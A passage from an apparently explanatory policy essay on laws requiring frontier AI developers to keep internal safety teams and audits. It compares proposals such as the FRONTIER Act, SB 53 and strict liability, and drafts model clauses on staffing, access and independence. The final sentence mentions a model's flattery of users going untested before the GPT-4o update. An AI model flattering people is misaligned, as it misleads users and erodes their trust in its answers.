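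Proposals also differ on who should do the checking. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Hadfield and Clark (2026) want governments to require developers to use government-licensed private regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would make certification by such bodies voluntary and protect companies that chose it from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

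ARI would begin with government examiners because it sees no healthy market for private ones yet. Part of the work would resemble the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. Examiners would check whether a developer follows its safety framework and judge whether the framework is good enough. Private firms could later help check compliance, but only the government could judge the framework itself.

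The FRONTIER Act would set different checks depending on a company's size. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, auditors would check only whether a large developer followed its framework, while a licensed verifier would also judge whether a very large developer's internal safety practices were adequate. The verifier's review comes closer to testing a safety team, but only about five companies would face it.

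Penalties have to be large enough to deter companies. A company that saved $50 million a year by leaving safety posts empty would have little to fear from a $1 million penalty, the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A fine based on the company's revenue would be harder to ignore. Ayobami suggests that companies should also need a licence before releasing some models, and a regulator could refuse the licence while important posts were vacant. The law would then need a grace period, so that one resignation did not stop a company's work.

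### Paperwork and misplaced responsibility

The most common objection is that companies will create the required team and carry on as before. Schuett expects some of this even with internal auditors. A pause is so expensive that staff have strong reasons to conclude that their safeguards are adequate, and executives can often influence auditors informally. He proposes that auditors attend meetings and interview staff as well as read documents. This would help, but the experience of American banks after the Dodd-Frank Act suggests that well-designed offices can still have no measurable effect.

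A law could also make engineers less careful, because they could assume that specialists will catch their mistakes. Schuett quotes a criticism of the three lines model, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The best reply is to keep the people who build a product legally responsible for its risks. The law could require the executive in charge to sign the release decision, with the safety staff's assessment attached. Some engineers would still rely on the specialists, but the executive would have a strong reason not to.

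### Scarce experts and small companies

Schuett acknowledges that few people understand both frontier AI and internal audit. He suggests that companies train auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. That would take time, and a new law would make companies, private verifiers and the government compete for the same people. ARI suggests that the government could use the special hiring and pay rules that apply to a national laboratory. Lawmakers could also introduce the duties in stages, starting with the largest developers.

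If companies staff their audits with former members of the safety team, some auditors will have to judge their own earlier work. Requiring a waiting period before they audit that work would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would worsen the shortage of auditors.

The burden on small companies is the easiest objection to answer, because a law can exempt them. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, for instance, would exempt start-ups and very small companies. A company that grew large enough to be covered could begin by hiring outsiders. The British online bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. However, an exemption based on revenue alone would also cover well-funded companies without products, and a small company can still build something dangerous.

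### Rules that go out of date

A statute that described today's safety team in detail could prevent a company from adopting a better arrangement. Schuett notes that in other industries, the law often states a general principle, such as a duty to have internal audit, and regulators fill in the details through guidance they can change more easily. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach by giving officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). ARI would update its standards in cycles without allowing lower safety margins, and the law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

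Voluntary standards could supply some of the details of a requirement. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls for regular reviews of risk management with "organizational roles and responsibilities clearly defined". Schuett thinks this language describes the role of internal audit and could become a basis for law. A requirement could also draw on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Outside bodies can certify that companies meet it, so regulators would not have to create a new system of checks.

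*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards have legal force even before a legislature adopts them, through the law on compensation for harm. A court deciding whether a company was careless can use a recognised standard to help judge what a careful company would have done.

General standards fit many kinds of organisation because they leave much to each one's judgement, so a company could meet them with a weak team. They can also lag behind the technology. The 2026 revision of American guidance on managing the risks of statistical and other models excluded generative AI and AI agents because they were "novel and rapidly evolving".

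### Liability or outside audits instead

Some critics would rather make companies pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how to prevent it. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. The institute compares frontier AI to activities the law treats as abnormally dangerous, such as blasting, and does not trust the most powerful companies to take reasonable care. A company facing that liability might set up a strong safety team without being required to.

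Liability works less well when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million a year. A safety programme that removed the danger for $1 billion a year would be well worth the money to society, but would cost shareholders more than it saved them. Liability can also discourage staff from writing down warnings that a court might read later. Compulsory safety work would help with the first problem, and a duty to keep records would help with the second.

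Others would rely on outside auditors, who are more independent than a company's own staff. Schuett sees them as a complement to internal audit, because outsiders may lack context, companies hesitate to show them sensitive work, and their audits usually cover a single point in time. Outside auditors also cannot fix a model themselves.

A weak regulator would undermine all these options. The Canary Institute points out in its commentary that the FRONTIER Act would give the new office no budget and no power to demand documents when it investigates an incident.

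### Redrafting a weak clause

Suppose a bill says that "every covered developer shall maintain an adequately resourced safety team". A company could comply by relabelling. It might take 60 engineers who stop its chatbot from insulting customers and call them the safety team, although nobody tests whether the chatbot can help with a cyberattack. A better clause would describe the work:

> Every covered developer shall employ staff whose main job is to find, test for and reduce the risks listed in this Act. Staff do not count if their bonus or promotion depends on a launch date or a sales target.

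The requirement would allow a company to place its specialists beside its engineers, as long as it does not reward the specialists for releasing products. Job descriptions are easy to rewrite, so an examiner would have to ask some of the staff how they spend their week.

The company could instead hire 60 excellent researchers, show them each model two days before launch and ignore their report. To prevent this, the clause needs to give them access and some power:

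> These staff shall have access to every model from the start of training, including versions without safeguards. Before the developer releases a model or puts it into wide internal use, the head of these staff shall send the independent directors a written assessment. If the head objects, the developer shall wait until the directors decide and record their reasons. Only the independent directors may appoint or dismiss the head.

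The words "internal use" matter because a model can do damage before its release, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

A company could still starve the team. It might keep all 60 researchers but give them one week and almost no computing power, then declare these resources "adequate". A minimum headcount would not help, and a fixed share of computing power could be too much for one company and too little for another. The clause can instead connect resources to the tests they have to support:

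> Each year, the developer shall give the regulator a plan listing its safety tests and the staff, time and computing power they require. The head shall report separately on whether the developer provided these resources. The developer shall give 30 days' notice, with reasons, before cutting any of them by more than 20%. Government examiners shall repeat a sample of the tests each year and may interview staff in private.

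The 20% and 30-day figures are only illustrations. A company might write an unambitious plan, so the regulator would also have to set minimum standards for the tests and compare developers' plans.

The redraft closes these three routes on paper, but it cannot make directors think independently or give them the knowledge to resolve a technical dispute. Safety staff who own shares in the company would still profit from a successful launch, even without a bonus. The head could avoid conflict by never objecting, and an examiner would struggle to tell this from a year in which every model was safe. A company could also follow the whole clause and still have no test for a serious fault, as OpenAI had none for flattery before the GPT-4o update.
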